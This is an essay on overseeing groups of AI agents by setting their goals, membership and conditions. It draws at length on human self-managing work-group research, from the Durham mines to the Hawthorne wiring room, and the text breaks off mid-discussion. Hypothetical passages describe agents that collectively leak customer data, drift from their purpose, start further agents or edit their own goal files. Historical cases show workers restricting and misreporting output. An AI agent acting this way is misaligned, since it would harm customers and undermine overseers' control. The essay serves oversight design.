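# Overseeing groups of AI agents by setting their goals, membership and environment

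## What it means to control a group through its conditions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Agents today commonly combine a large language model, which plans, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and feeds the results back. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense because it has no such loop.

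Organisations increasingly run many agents at once. Agents whose actions affect one another form an agent collective, even if no one intended them to be a group. The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for what the collective does.

An overseer can use action approval, in which a person accepts or rejects individual actions or outputs before they take effect. With indirect control, the overseer instead sets the group's goals, membership and environment, and lets its members choose their actions. Managers of people have long used both methods. Much of the thinking about indirect control comes from research on human teams, including autonomous work groups, which receive a whole task and decide among themselves how to do it.

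Suppose a company uses 100 agents to maintain its software. They read bug reports, write fixes, run tests, update the outside code the software depends on, and release new versions. Some edit the same files, and some check the others' changes. The overseer is the head of engineering, who wants the software to keep running, protect customers' data and stay easy to change.

### Why approving every action does not scale

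If 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour, the collective takes 6,000. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take 50 person-hours for every hour the collective works, so one reviewer can keep up with only two agents. Review also slows the agents down. Even if a reviewer is always free, an action that took a minute now takes a minute and a half.

These figures are round assumptions, and a reviewer might pass a routine command in three seconds. Even at that speed, the work would occupy five people full time, and three seconds is too short to read a change to a program. The overseer could instead review one action in 50, which is a full-time job for one person and leaves 98% of the actions unreviewed.

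The effort of directing agents individually rises at least in proportion to their number, according to a survey of robot swarms by Kolling and colleagues, cited in *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025). Making each review easier does not change this. Zhou proposes a supervising agent that assigns the work and gives the person summaries, but had not yet tested the design with users. The person would have less to read but would depend on the supervising agent to pass on whatever matters.

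Another problem would remain even with more reviewers. For example, one of the 100 agents, chasing a bug, might make the software write more detail into its log files, including details that happen to contain customers' addresses. Another agent, working to speed up fault-finding, might give an outside analytics service access to the log folder. A third might keep log files for a year instead of a week, so that rare faults are easier to trace. Each change has a sensible reason, and a different reviewer could reasonably approve each one on a different day, but together the changes would give the outside service a year of customers' addresses.

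This would be collective misalignment, meaning group behaviour that conflicts with what the overseer wants and that nobody would predict from testing the members individually.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a single agent, using the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner reviews each reply, she is making every decision herself again and no longer has a reason to use the secretary. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may not recognise a harm until it has built up. The paper adds that people are bad at sustained monitoring because their attention wanders and anomalies start to look normal.

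Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human effort to before and after the action. The owner writes down rules, constraints, values and the circumstances in which the agent must stop and hand over to her. Afterwards she inspects what happened and revises the document. They see this as an addition to live intervention, and some approvals may well be worth keeping, if only because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it shows that the method can fail in the specification, in its translation into something the agent can use, in the agent's compliance, or in the inspection. With 100 agents, the effects they have on each other can also cause failures.

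### The conditions an overseer can set

Goals are the most familiar condition. Zhou distinguishes a goal, a state of affairs to bring about, from a task, a procedure for bringing it about. For example, searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks that serve the goal of holding a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. For the software agents, a goal might be that no known security hole stays open for more than seven days. The agents would then choose which hole to close first and how. They would also decide between a quick repair and keeping the program easy to change when the two conflict, unless the overseer has ranked those aims.

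Membership covers which agents are in the group, how many there are and how alike they are. The overseer might use 100 copies of one model or a mixture of models from several developers, with a few agents that specialise in security. The members may still divide the work in ways the overseer did not foresee. For example, an agent included to check code might end up writing most of it.

Interaction structure means who can communicate with whom, who holds authority over whom, and which resources and permissions members share. Its particular strength is making an action impossible. For example, an agent without the password to the customer database cannot read the data, whatever its instructions are. Within those limits, the agents decide what to tell each other and how to use their access.

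A rule forbids or requires an action, but agents can still break it. A sanction penalizes a member only after someone detects a violation. For example, an agent that releases code without running the tests might lose the right to release anything for a day. The agent still decides whether to comply, and it decides everything the rule does not cover.

These categories overlap in practice. For example, adding an agent that can block other agents' releases changes both the membership and the lines of authority. Unlike a command, all four make some behaviour more likely, or rule some out, without fixing what happens next. The psychologist J. Richard Hackman, who spent decades studying work teams, came to think that this was true of human groups in general. In *From causes to conditions in group research* (2012), he argued that cause-and-effect models are of limited use for understanding how groups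 behave.

### Controlling behaviour, outputs or values

Whichever conditions the overseer chooses, they need some reason to believe that the work is going well. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), by the management scholar William Ouchi, sets out what those reasons can be. It starts from a puzzle at a company that distributed spare parts. The purchasing department had a staff of 22, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses, which only stored and shipped the items, employed about 1,400 people, including about 150 managers.

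Ouchi's explanation is that the two departments had different things to check. A purchaser asked three or four manufacturers for a price and compared the answers, with some allowance for each supplier's reliability. Because the suppliers were competing, comparing their prices was most of what the purchaser had to do to judge them. A warehouse foreman had no such price to use, and had to watch people work, check their daily output and compare both with written rules.

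Ouchi argues that, in general, an organisation can measure what people do or what results from it. Which is feasible depends on how well the organisation understands the steps that lead to a good result and how well it can measure that result.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps are well understood** | Control behaviour or outputs (the Apollo moon programme) | Control behaviour (a tin-can factory) |
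| **Steps are poorly understood** | Control outputs (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

Managers of a can factory can check whether every machine and worker follows the right procedure. If they all do, the cans must be good, and nobody needs to inspect them. Nobody can write a procedure for choosing dresses that will sell, but a dress shop can measure the result by counting sales and markdowns. The moon programme could have used either method, and it had hundreds of ground controllers watch every step because a single failure would have been intolerable. Overseers may therefore need to watch the work even when they can measure its result.

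The laboratory can do neither, because it may take decades to learn how valuable a discovery is. Instead, it hires people whose long training has given them the right values, and honours those who display them. Ouchi calls this kind of organisation a clan, in contrast to markets, which rely on prices, and bureaucracies, which rely on rules and supervision.

Action approval is the strictest form of behaviour control, and on Ouchi's account it works only where the reviewer can tell a good step from a bad one by looking at it. The reviewer can do this for parts of the software agents' job. The safe way to update outside code, for example, is well known, so the overseer can make it a rule. The software's speed and uptime are easy to measure. But the overseer can't easily judge from either the agents' steps or this month's results whether the code will still be easy to change in three years, and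 so depends on the agents' own dispositions for that.

Software is a fairly easy case because programs can check much of the output and errors surface quickly, as Reid and colleagues point out. In law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the work. But even in software, automatic checks cover only what somebody thought to measure. Ouchi expects control by measurement to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior" when it is unclear what counts as good performance.

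Relying on values also has drawbacks. Ouchi's rule is that an organisation can tolerate members whose aims differ from its own only as far as it can measure their performance, and can tolerate vague measurement only if their aims hardly differ. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) restates this in terms of efficiency. Markets suit cases where aims diverge and performance is clear, clans suit cases where aims hardly differ and performance is hard to measure, and bureaucracies suit cases in between. Clans also cope badly with turnover and mixed membership. Ouchi warned in the earlier paper that, because a clan's members barely monitor one another, it can drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

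Agents may not be able to form a clan. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no professional upbringing and no tacit knowledge of the organisation, and that talking to it may not change its underlying dispositions. An overseer must therefore spell out reasons that a human colleague would have absorbed. This probably overstates the contrast, since a model learns many professional norms from the human writing in its training data. But it is hard to know which of those norms the model will act on, and the overseer has usually had no part in its training.

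### How much authority the group holds

An overseer also has to decide how much responsibility to hand over to the group. *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (Hackman, 1983) sorts teams by who is responsible for what. Every team carries out the task. In a manager-led team, such as a cabin crew whose duties planners have set out in advance, management does everything else. A self-managing team also monitors its own work and changes its methods when they are not succeeding. A self-designing team can choose its members and restructure its task as well. Its managers remain responsible only for the surrounding organisation, such as rewards, training and information. *Why Teams Don't Work* (Hackman, 1998) adds the self-governing team, such as a string quartet, which also sets its own direction.

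| Who is responsible for | Manager-led | Self-managing | Self-designing | Self-governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Team | Team | Team | Team |
| Monitoring the work | Manager | Team | Team | Team |
| Designing the group | Manager | Manager | Team | Team |
| Setting its direction | Manager | Manager | Manager | Team |

Indirect control, as defined here, corresponds to self-management. The overseer designs the group and sets its direction, and the agents do the work and manage it from hour to hour. Hackman thought this a good division for people, with managers setting the goals unapologetically and leaving the methods to the team. Managers who hand over everything risk anarchy or a team that heads in the wrong direction, while dictating procedures loses much of the benefit of having a team. The advice comes from observing real teams, not from experiments, which Hackman thought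 were rarely practical in working organisations. He judged that perhaps four of the 33 groups he and his colleagues studied closely were effective, so many of the cases he generalised from were failures.

The level of authority that software agents have depends on what their permissions allow, so they may have more authority than the overseer intended, without any manager deciding to give it to them. If they can start further agents whenever they are busy, they are designing their own group. If they can edit the file that holds their goals, they can govern themselves.

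### What reliable steering would require

The idea that an overseer can reliably steer a collective through its conditions combines four claims, and a collective could satisfy only some of them.

To control a group through its conditions, the intended behaviour must occur regularly. Reid and colleagues distinguish being able to succeed from succeeding consistently over repeated trials, and the difference matters at scale. If software agents release 20 changes a day and 99% of them are sound, a bad one goes out every five days on average. The conditions must also cause the behaviour. Hackman objected to reports of large gains from introducing teams in factories because the factories being compared usually differed in technology, labour market and senior managers too. Causes are easier to test with agents than with people, since an experimenter can run the same task many times and change one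 condition.

The behaviour has to persist. Hackman noticed that almost any new programme brings improvements at first, because managers who examine a workplace closely find things to fix. Only a long study can show whether the gains last. The danger is drift, a lasting departure of the group's behaviour from the purpose set for it. Good behaviour from the software agents in their first week is weak evidence of how they will behave in their sixth month, when they will be working from notes and shortcuts they have left for one another.

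Control through conditions has to hold in new situations. Hackman reviewed research on groups in 1983 and found that results from one type of task often failed to carry over to another. He concluded that the generalisations were too weak and unstable to guide managers. For the software agents, a new situation might be a major outage or a replacement model from the developer. An overseer who has only watched the agents fix routine bugs has learned little about how the group would behave in either case.

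Finally, someone has to notice failures in time to correct them. The time available depends on the damage. The company can withdraw a faulty release within minutes of discovering it, but it cannot take back customers' addresses once an outsider has copied them. The agents' speed also makes delay more harmful. If they take 6,000 actions an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed from midnight until eight in the morning will be followed by 48,000 more actions, some of which will have built on the mistake.

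## How self-managing work groups were designed and what they achieved

Researchers have studied indirect control in human work groups since about 1950. Much of the early work came from the Tavistock Institute in London. According to Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design*, the therapists and researchers who founded it in 1946 wanted to bring to industry the group methods they had used to help soldiers recover from the war. Their approach, sociotechnical systems research, began in coal mines and treats work as a social system and a technical system that have to fit each other.

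### How the longwall broke up the mining teams

Before mechanisation, British miners commonly worked in small groups that managed themselves and took responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, describes how longwall working ended this. Machines cut under a coal face at least 80 yards long, men blasted the coal loose and shovelled it onto a conveyor, and others moved the conveyor and roof supports forward for the next cut. One cycle took three shifts and about 40 men. Mine managers split it into single tasks, gave each man one, and left supervisors to coordinate the work.

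Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the damage in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951). The tasks still depended on one another, but the men doing them no longer belonged to the same group or even worked the same shift. Supervisors had to coordinate the work, which the old groups had done for themselves, and they increasingly did it by coercion. Output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism in the industry averaged 20%.

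The two men had also seen an alternative in a new seam at Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, where the miners had proposed working in groups that swapped tasks and shifts and needed very little supervision. The miners told Trist that they had adapted customs from before mechanisation, so the arrangement that the Tavistock researchers came to recommend was largely the workers' own invention. Output was high, absence was low and accidents were rare. The colliery's managers and the area general manager were willing to see the arrangement spread to other mines, but the regional coal board, which was tightening managerial control at the time, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. It said that publicity would raise expectations it could not meet.

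### Two ways of working the same seam

Trist and his colleagues searched the other coalfields for a place to continue, but the board and the miners' union were both willing only in Durham. Some Durham miners already worked longwall faces in self-regulating groups, known locally as composite working. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one such face with a conventional face in the same seam at a neighbouring pit. The paper revises two chapters of *Organizational Choice*, the team's 1963 book on the Durham studies.

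The conventional face had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay agreement. The composite face had 41 men in a single group. They divided the pay equally, were jointly responsible for everything, and decided among themselves who would do which job on which shift.

On the conventional face, the company paid the men who cut the coal by the yard and the men who shovelled it, the fillers, by the ton. Neither group had any reason to care how they left the face. The fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and the men who came to move the conveyor had to clear it before they could start. They did not object, because the company paid them extra for it. The researchers called this "made work". The conventional team spent 32% of its time on activities outside the production cycle, and 25 of those 32 percentage points were work that one group had created for another. The team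 on the composite face spent less than 1% of its time on activities outside the cycle.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
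| Tons of coal per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The composite system was about a fifth more productive after adjusting for differences in conditions between the two faces (last row). The raw tonnage overstates its advantage, at about 50%, because its coal was thicker (26 inches, compared with 21 at the other face) and it was less affected by breakdowns in the system that hauled the coal away.

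Supervision changed as much as output did. On the conventional face, the deputies, or first-line supervisors, had spent their time dealing with emergencies and haggling over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven in the composite agreement. Deputies on the composite faces could attend to safety and supplies, though several felt at first that their jobs had vanished. One of the three supervisors at the next level was no longer needed, and the colliery manager said he didn't know he had the composite faces in his pit.

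Trist and colleagues thought that comparing one pair of coal faces was enough to establish the direction of the difference but not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. The composite team shared one wage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-management from the effect of a pay system that no longer rewarded men for leaving a mess. The team had also chosen its own members, who may have been better or more willing workers.

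A second comparison removes both problems. It compared the composite face with an adjacent one, where another self-selected team worked the same seam with the same equipment, pay agreement and range of skills. But the two teams organised themselves differently. Men on the first panel (a pair of faces worked as a unit) mostly kept to one job and one place, while men on the second rotated through the jobs and moved freely between faces.

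Both panels did well, losing only 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles between them over 20 months. The rotating team extracted two or three percentage points more of the available coal and was ahead in every period. The larger difference was in one-day absences towards the end, when the coal thinned and the work grew heavier. They doubled on the first panel but hardly changed on the rotating team. Each shift on the first panel tried to clear any backlog it inherited before handing over, so the strain fell on whoever happened to be there, whereas the rotating team let a backlog carry over for two or three shifts.

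In the coal studies, management gave two similar teams nearly identical conditions, but the teams ended up organised differently. Both ways of organising were acceptable in normal times, and it became clear which coped better only when the seam was bad. This is the most instructive result in the studies for anyone who hopes to steer a group by setting its conditions.

### The loom sheds at Ahmedabad

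The Durham researchers compared existing arrangements, but A. K. Rice, also of the Tavistock, helped create a new one. In 1953 he visited the Calico Mills, a textile company with 9,000 employees in Ahmedabad, India, and suggested through an interpreter that a group of workers might take charge of a group of looms. The next day, the workers in a shed of automatic looms came back with a scheme and asked management's permission to try it. According to Trist, the results exceeded everyone's expectations, and the company later extended the method to its sheds of non-automatic looms.

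More than 20 years later, Trist learned that the automatic sheds had kept the group method and their high performance, while the non-automatic sheds had slowly gone back to conventional working. In the non-automatic sheds, training had lapsed, new middle managers knew little about what had been done, and senior managers had turned to marketing and diversification. The other mill owners in the city never adopted the method. The leader of the textile workers' union told Trist that these owners did not want to share power.

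Ahmedabad is weaker evidence than Durham of what the groups caused, because the workers negotiated a new progressive pay scheme along with them, and Rice's book also covers an experimental reorganisation of the company's management. It is better evidence about whether such groups last, because one company used the same method in two kinds of shed and it lasted in only one.

### Designing a group step by step

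The Tavistock Institute's researchers needed a procedure from the 1960s, when Norwegian employers and unions invited the institute to help redesign factories. Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, summarized their experience in nine principles in 1976 and revised them in 1987. The principles are easiest to follow in the order a designer would use them.

A designer starts with a whole task, which is a set of activities that together produce something recognisable, and defines the individual jobs later. In the mine, the whole task was the complete cycle of cutting, filling and moving forward. The designer then looks for what can go wrong. Fred Emery, who worked with Trist, developed a method for this at a Norwegian paper mill. The designer lists each operation that changes the material and identifies the key variances, which are the departures from the norm that most affect quantity,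 quality or cost. A table then records who controls each variance and which variances pass from one department to another.

Cherns's rule is that if a group can't eliminate a variance, the people who first meet it should control it, as near as possible to where it arises. The coal that the fillers left behind is an example of what happens otherwise. A small problem in one group became the next group's first job of the shift, and a deputy had to negotiate a price for it.

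The rule affects where to draw the boundaries between groups. Cherns put them where the work has a natural break, such as a change of technology or a gap in time, because a boundary through the middle of a closely connected process turns ordinary faults into disputes between departments. He also wanted figures on a group's performance to go first to the group, since it is the one that can act on them, rather than to its managers, as in a conventional company. Mumford reports that when Volvo replaced the assembly line at its Kalmar plant with self-managing groups, those separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than a bureaucracy would have done, and needed excellent information systems to coordinate at all.

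The most important principle for indirect control is minimal critical specification, which means that the designer must fix what is absolutely essential and should fix nothing more. According to Mumford, in practice people often take this to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* adds that every detail left open gives future workers an option when they face circumstances the designer did not foresee.

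The second half of the principle, that whatever is essential must be specified, is easy to forget. Deputies in the Durham mines had a statutory duty to test for gas and enforce the rules on roof supports, whatever else the men decided for themselves. For the software agents in the earlier example, a ban on sending customers' data outside the company would be essential, but the order in which to fix bugs would not. However, the principle includes no test for what is essential. Designers who leave something out are assuming that the group will handle it acceptably, and they will sometimes find out only afterwards that they were wrong.

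Cherns's other principles support these. Members need more skills than the day's work requires, so that they can cover for one another. Pay and management have to reward the behaviour the design calls for, and managers have to cooperate if the company wants its workers to do so. Future members should help design the work. The design has to be revised continually because circumstances change.

Morita (森田, 2007), in a Japanese history of the principles, lists two that are absent from the 1976 version: power and authority, and organisation for the transition. On the first, Mumford distinguishes groups that have the authority to decide but lack the means, such as adequate information, from groups that have both. Only groups with both can properly be held responsible for the result.

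All this summarizes experience, and it is persuasive as a summary. But the projects usually changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from them which principles produced the results.

### Why supervisors were told to manage the boundary

Trist argued that when a group controls its own variances, its supervisor should manage the conditions around the group and leave it free to manage what happens inside. A deputy did this by making sure that empty coal tubs arrived on time, rather than by telling the fillers how to shovel. The reasoning comes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. A team whose members can swap jobs and help each other can correct a wider range of problems than the same people could if each answered separately to a supervisor.

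Self-managing groups could need very few supervisors. Trist cites Seymour Melman's study of the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, where 12,000 workers had only 70 foremen in the early 1950s. The car workers organised themselves into 15 "gangs" of 50 to 500 people. Each gang negotiated a bonus for its output and decided who did which job, while the foremen controlled what crossed the boundaries between stages of production. The company paid much higher wages than its competitors and still had lower unit costs. But it was also quick to introduce automated equipment, so it is hard to attribute these results entirely to the gangs.

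Managing a team's boundary is an active job. For *Managing from the boundary* (2003), Druskat and Wheeler interviewed the external leaders of self-managing teams, who stand outside a team but answer for its results. They asked the leaders and team members about critical incidents, which are specific occasions when things went well or badly, and also interviewed and surveyed managers. The study took place at a large manufacturing plant with 300 such teams, according to *How to Lead a Self-Managing Team*, the version written for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

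The best leaders there moved back and forth between the team and the rest of the company rather than staying out of the way. They did much more than encourage the team. They built relationships on both sides, gathered information the team needed, persuaded the team and outsiders to support one another, and gave the team authority to act.

Interviews on this subject can mislead because people give leaders too much credit. Hackman describes a study in which the psychologist Richard Corn asked members of many kinds of team for the root cause of their team's performance. In teams doing well, over 60% of the first explanations concerned somebody's personality or behaviour, often the leader's, compared with 40% in teams doing badly. Druskat and Wheeler compared superior leaders with average ones, so some of what they heard may have been reasons people came up with to justify their praise.

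However, a broader test points to the same conclusion. *A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* (Leicht-Deobald, Backmann and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 studies covering 10,848 teams. Teams whose boundaries were actively managed tended to perform better, although the results of individual studies ranged from clear benefits to harm. Efforts to connect a team with outsiders were associated with larger gains than efforts to shield it from them. Dealings with people outside the organisation were also associated with larger gains than dealings inside it.

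The benefit was also greater when formal leaders did the work than when members did. The researchers tentatively attribute this to leaders being better at the shielding. Members who spend time on outside relations also have less time for the task, which is presumably one reason to give the job to someone else. The analysis covered work teams in general, so it is only indirect evidence about self-managing ones. Part of the association may also run the other way, since outsiders are more willing to help a team that is already succeeding.

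### Good design against good coaching

An overseer with limited time has to choose between improving a group's conditions and stepping in to help it work better. In *How Leaders Foster Self-Managing Team Effectiveness*, Wageman (2001) compared the two in a field study of how leaders designed their self-managing teams and how well they coached them hands-on. Design and coaching both influenced how far the teams managed themselves, how well members got on, and how satisfied they were, but only design affected how well the teams did their task.

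Good coaching helped well-designed teams more than badly designed ones, and bad coaching harmed well-designed teams less. If a team has no real common task, its leader can't make up for that by asking good questions at the weekly meeting.

In a later account of her first field research, Wageman describes spending more than a year with customer-service staff whose company had just reorganised them into self-managing teams. Many were teams in name only, whose members kept serving their own customers in their own way. Three things best explained which teams were effective: work that made sense for a team to do, a clear shared purpose, and rewards for the team's performance. The supervisors' behaviour, which she had expected to matter a good deal, came "a distant 6th".

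This field study is the best direct support in the human research for setting conditions rather than intervening, but the leaders chose their own designs. A leader who designs a team well may also be good at getting it resources or picking the right people, and such a study can't fully separate the effects of those abilities from the effects of the design.

It also seems to conflict with the finding that good external leaders are busy. The most likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different kinds of activity. Coaching deals with how members work together, whereas the best leaders in Druskat and Wheeler's study worked mostly on the team's surroundings. If so, both studies support paying attention to conditions, some of which need continual upkeep.

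### What happened over a longer period

Toby Wall and colleagues carried out the most demanding long-term test, reported in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986). They followed shop-floor workers at a British confectionery manufacturer for more than two years and compared autonomous groups with conventionally organised workers. The company had decided who worked in which way, so assignment to the groups was not random, but repeated measurement let the researchers distinguish initial enthusiasm from lasting change.

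Workers in the autonomous groups became and stayed more satisfied with the work itself, but their satisfaction with pay and conditions rose only temporarily. Wall and colleagues found no clear effect on motivation, commitment to the company, individual performance or staff turnover. The company gained financially by employing fewer supervisors. These results were modest compared with the Durham figures.

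Other studies had conflicting results. Morgeson and colleagues list some that found benefits from team-based work, several with mixed results, including Wall's, and one with negative results. They suggest that some companies adopted teams because teams were fashionable. Membership may also explain part of the variation. *The Trouble with Self-Managing Teams*, from Smith School of Business, describes a study in which self-management helped only teams whose members had the same goal orientation, meaning roughly what they hoped to get out of the task. Information did not flow well in the other teams.

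Hackman offers another explanation for the mixed results. The teams he observed tended to be either very good or very bad, and he compared a team to an audio amplifier, which makes both signal and noise louder. If he is right, the average effect is misleading, and an overseer who sets up ten groups should expect a few to do much better than closely managed workers would and a few to do much worse.

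Even groups that did well had trouble surviving. Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania studied a very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, and found that only two still existed. Layoffs in the recession of the mid-1970s had broken up some. Others faded when the manager who had started them left, even if they had done well economically. Mumford says that many companies tried to restructure during the 1970s but few had any long-term success, and that bureaucracy seemed safer to those in charge.

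In these cases the surrounding organisation usually failed, rather than the group. Managers stopped training people, changed the pay system or lost interest. A coal-mining scheme in the East Midlands collapsed within a year or two after the union negotiated special pay for operators of new machines. The special pay split the teams, and bonuses for particular classes of worker split them further. Under indirect control, an overseer does not have to supervise the work but must still supervise the conditions, and organisations did this badly.

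### Output, satisfaction and management's purpose

These studies took place in atypical settings. When the researchers looked for another coalfield where both the board and the union would accept them, they found only Durham. The employer in Ahmedabad was willing to share some control, unlike neighbouring employers. Hackman thought that experiments were rarely practical in workplaces and would have a similar weakness, because a company that let researchers randomly assign its employees to teams would be unusual, and findings from it might not apply elsewhere.

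People may also work differently because someone is paying attention to them, which is called the Hawthorne effect after studies at an American factory. This is a serious worry at Ahmedabad, where a visiting researcher started the change. It is less of a worry in Durham, where the coal faces were ordinary production units and the composite panels performed well for 20 months.

The larger difficulty for an overseer is that the researchers counted satisfaction and low absence as successes in themselves, because sociotechnical designers wanted work to be more humane and democratic as well as more efficient. An employer can't tell from either measure whether a group is pursuing the employer's aims. A satisfied group may have settled on a comfortable pace, and some groups did use their freedom in ways their managers had not intended.

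Output is a better guide, but it measures only part of a group's purpose. As the seam in Durham grew thinner and stonier, both composite panels sent up more and more stone with the coal. The men were not defying management, since everyone had accepted from the start that careful sorting would put the daily cycle at risk. When there was not time for both, they let the sorting slip and kept the cycle going, which was what management watched most closely.

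A researcher would need to see what a self-managing group does when its interests conflict with its purpose to know whether it keeps to that purpose. The composite panels seldom faced that conflict, because every man drew an equal share of a common wage and 42% of what he could earn depended on output.

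## How self-managing groups of people drifted from management's aims

The Durham miners' pay gave them good reason to want most of what their employer wanted. Other groups had less reason to share their employers' aims, and some used their freedom to pursue their own. Groups have also drifted from their purpose without any member intending it, because they applied a value too strictly, stopped checking one another's work, or came under pressure from outsiders.

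### The wiremen's idea of a day's work

The best-known case comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in Chicago. From November 1931 to May 1932, researchers watched 14 men at work in a separate room, the Bank Wiring Observation Room. Nine wired banks of terminals for telephone exchanges, three soldered the connections, and two inspected the work. Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric described what happened in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

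The men had a supervisor and a prescribed method, so they were not an autonomous work group. But the company relied on a group pay scheme to make them work hard. It paid their whole department a fixed sum for each unit finished, and divided the money according to each man's hours and hourly rate. Management expected the men to raise their output and press slower colleagues to do the same. It also set each wireman a daily target of 7,312 connections.

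The wiremen considered two finished units a proper day's work, which came to 6,000 or 6,600 connections depending on the type. They called a man who did much more a "rate-buster" and a man who did much less a "chiseler". Anyone who told a supervisor something that might harm a colleague was a "squealer". Offenders could expect mockery or a hard punch on the upper arm, which the men called "binging". Most wiremen slowed down or stopped once they had done enough. To make their output look steady, they reported less than they had produced on good days and more on bad ones. They also claimed too much time for stoppages beyond their control. Their immediate supervisor knew about much of this and let it pass.

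The men had brought these habits with them, since their output had been much the same before they moved into the room. The company's records couldn't reveal the practice because they relied on what the men reported. Researchers discovered it by interviewing some 21,000 employees and learning that workers had their own expectations about "reasonable" output. An observer then sat in the wiring room for six months and compared what the men did with what they reported. *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"* (Brannigan and Zwerman, 2001) reports that senior executives almost suppressed the 1939 book because they were alarmed by its claim that managers in the bank wiring shop could barely control output, or even judge how much was appropriate.

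The pay scheme had so little effect partly because each man gained little from his own extra work. In a department of 100 men with equal pay, a man who wired 10% more would increase the shared fund, and so his own pay, by 0.1%. A good record could eventually raise his hourly rate, but his colleagues' displeasure was immediate. If all 100 men wired 10% more, each would earn 10% more, provided the company left the piece rate alone. The men expected it to cut the rate, raise the target, lay people off or reprimand the slower workers.

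Sharing the money among fewer people would have strengthened the incentive. In another Hawthorne experiment, begun in 1927, five women assembled relays, and the company based their pay on the output of their group alone. Their output rose from about 50 relays an hour to 60 or 70. But the researchers also changed the women's rest breaks, hours and supervision, and replaced two who seemed to be holding back. One of the replacements, whose family was short of money, worked very fast and urged the others on. Brannigan and Zwerman therefore object to crediting the pay scheme with the whole increase.

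Guaranteeing both the wiremen's piece rate and their jobs might have eased their fear of what the company would do if they produced more, but a smaller pay group would not have. Western Electric could hardly have made a believable promise about jobs in 1932, when the Depression had left so little demand for parts that the company ended the relay experiment in June.

Close-knit groups can keep output high as well as hold it down. Seashore (1954), in *Group Cohesiveness in the Industrial Work Group*, compared 228 groups at a manufacturer of heavy machinery. Members of cohesive groups produced more similar amounts than members of loose ones, and the cohesive groups were more likely to be well above or well below the plant's average. They tended to be above it when their members felt the company supported them. An overseer who builds a close team therefore strengthens whatever norm the team adopts,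 and how its members regard the company strongly influences that norm.

Norms can also benefit some members at the expense of others. The Smith School of Business article describes a chain of beauty shops that let self-managing teams decide how to divide the commission on prepaid gift cards. The chain assumed that the workers knew best who deserved credit for a sale, but women sold more than their male colleagues and earned 24% less. The chain could have prevented this by paying commission on recorded sales, but then it would not have used whatever the teams knew about who had helped a colleague close a sale.

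### What historians dispute about Hawthorne

The name "Hawthorne effect" comes mainly from the relay experiment and from earlier tests of factory lighting, in which output rose whether researchers brightened or dimmed the lights. Critics have repeatedly disputed that evidence. Alex Carey argued in 1967 that the relay results were consistent with money being the main influence on the women's work. In 1992, Stephen Jones reanalysed the relay data and found essentially no sign of a Hawthorne effect.

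Brannigan and Zwerman reply that such critics ignore most of the research, including the wiring room study, where being watched had no noticeable effect on output. The evidence that the men there restricted their output is stronger than the evidence for the Hawthorne effect. Historians disagree more about why the men did it than about whether they did.

Roethlisberger and Dickson thought that the norm protected the group's friendships and standing from interference by engineers and managers, and that the wiremen were mostly not acting on an economic calculation. The men gave vague and sometimes inconsistent reasons, and none could describe having suffered what they feared. The company's policy was also to leave a piece rate alone unless the manufacturing process changed.

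In *Manufacturing Knowledge* (1991), Gillespie uses the original Hawthorne records and the researchers' private papers to argue that the Harvard professors and the company's managers shared an interest in playing down workers' economic motives and workers' understanding of their own situation. Lupton's *On the Shop Floor* (1963, reissued 2003) is also more sympathetic to workers' reasoning than the Hawthorne researchers were. Lupton worked in two British factories. In one, which made electrical components, he found that workers together manipulated their output and bookings to keep their earnings steady. In the other, which made waterproof clothing, people mostly looked after themselves and had no common limit.

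If the wiremen were acting on sentiment, a company might change their behaviour by listening to them and explaining its policies, but if they had good reason to expect layoffs, it would have to change their terms of employment. The expectation of layoffs seems the more convincing explanation, because the plant was running out of work. The policy on piece rates was also less reassuring than it sounds, because management decided when to change the process. But the men's loyalty to slower colleagues fits either explanation, and both motives were probably present.

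### How commitment became a rule about lateness

The wiremen's norm fell short of management's request, but James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes a group that went further than its managers had asked. Barker studied a small American circuit-board manufacturer, which he called ISE Communications. In 1988, it replaced shop-floor supervision with self-managing teams. In a broad statement of values, managers asked each person to take responsibility and show commitment, and they largely left the teams to decide what that meant in practice.

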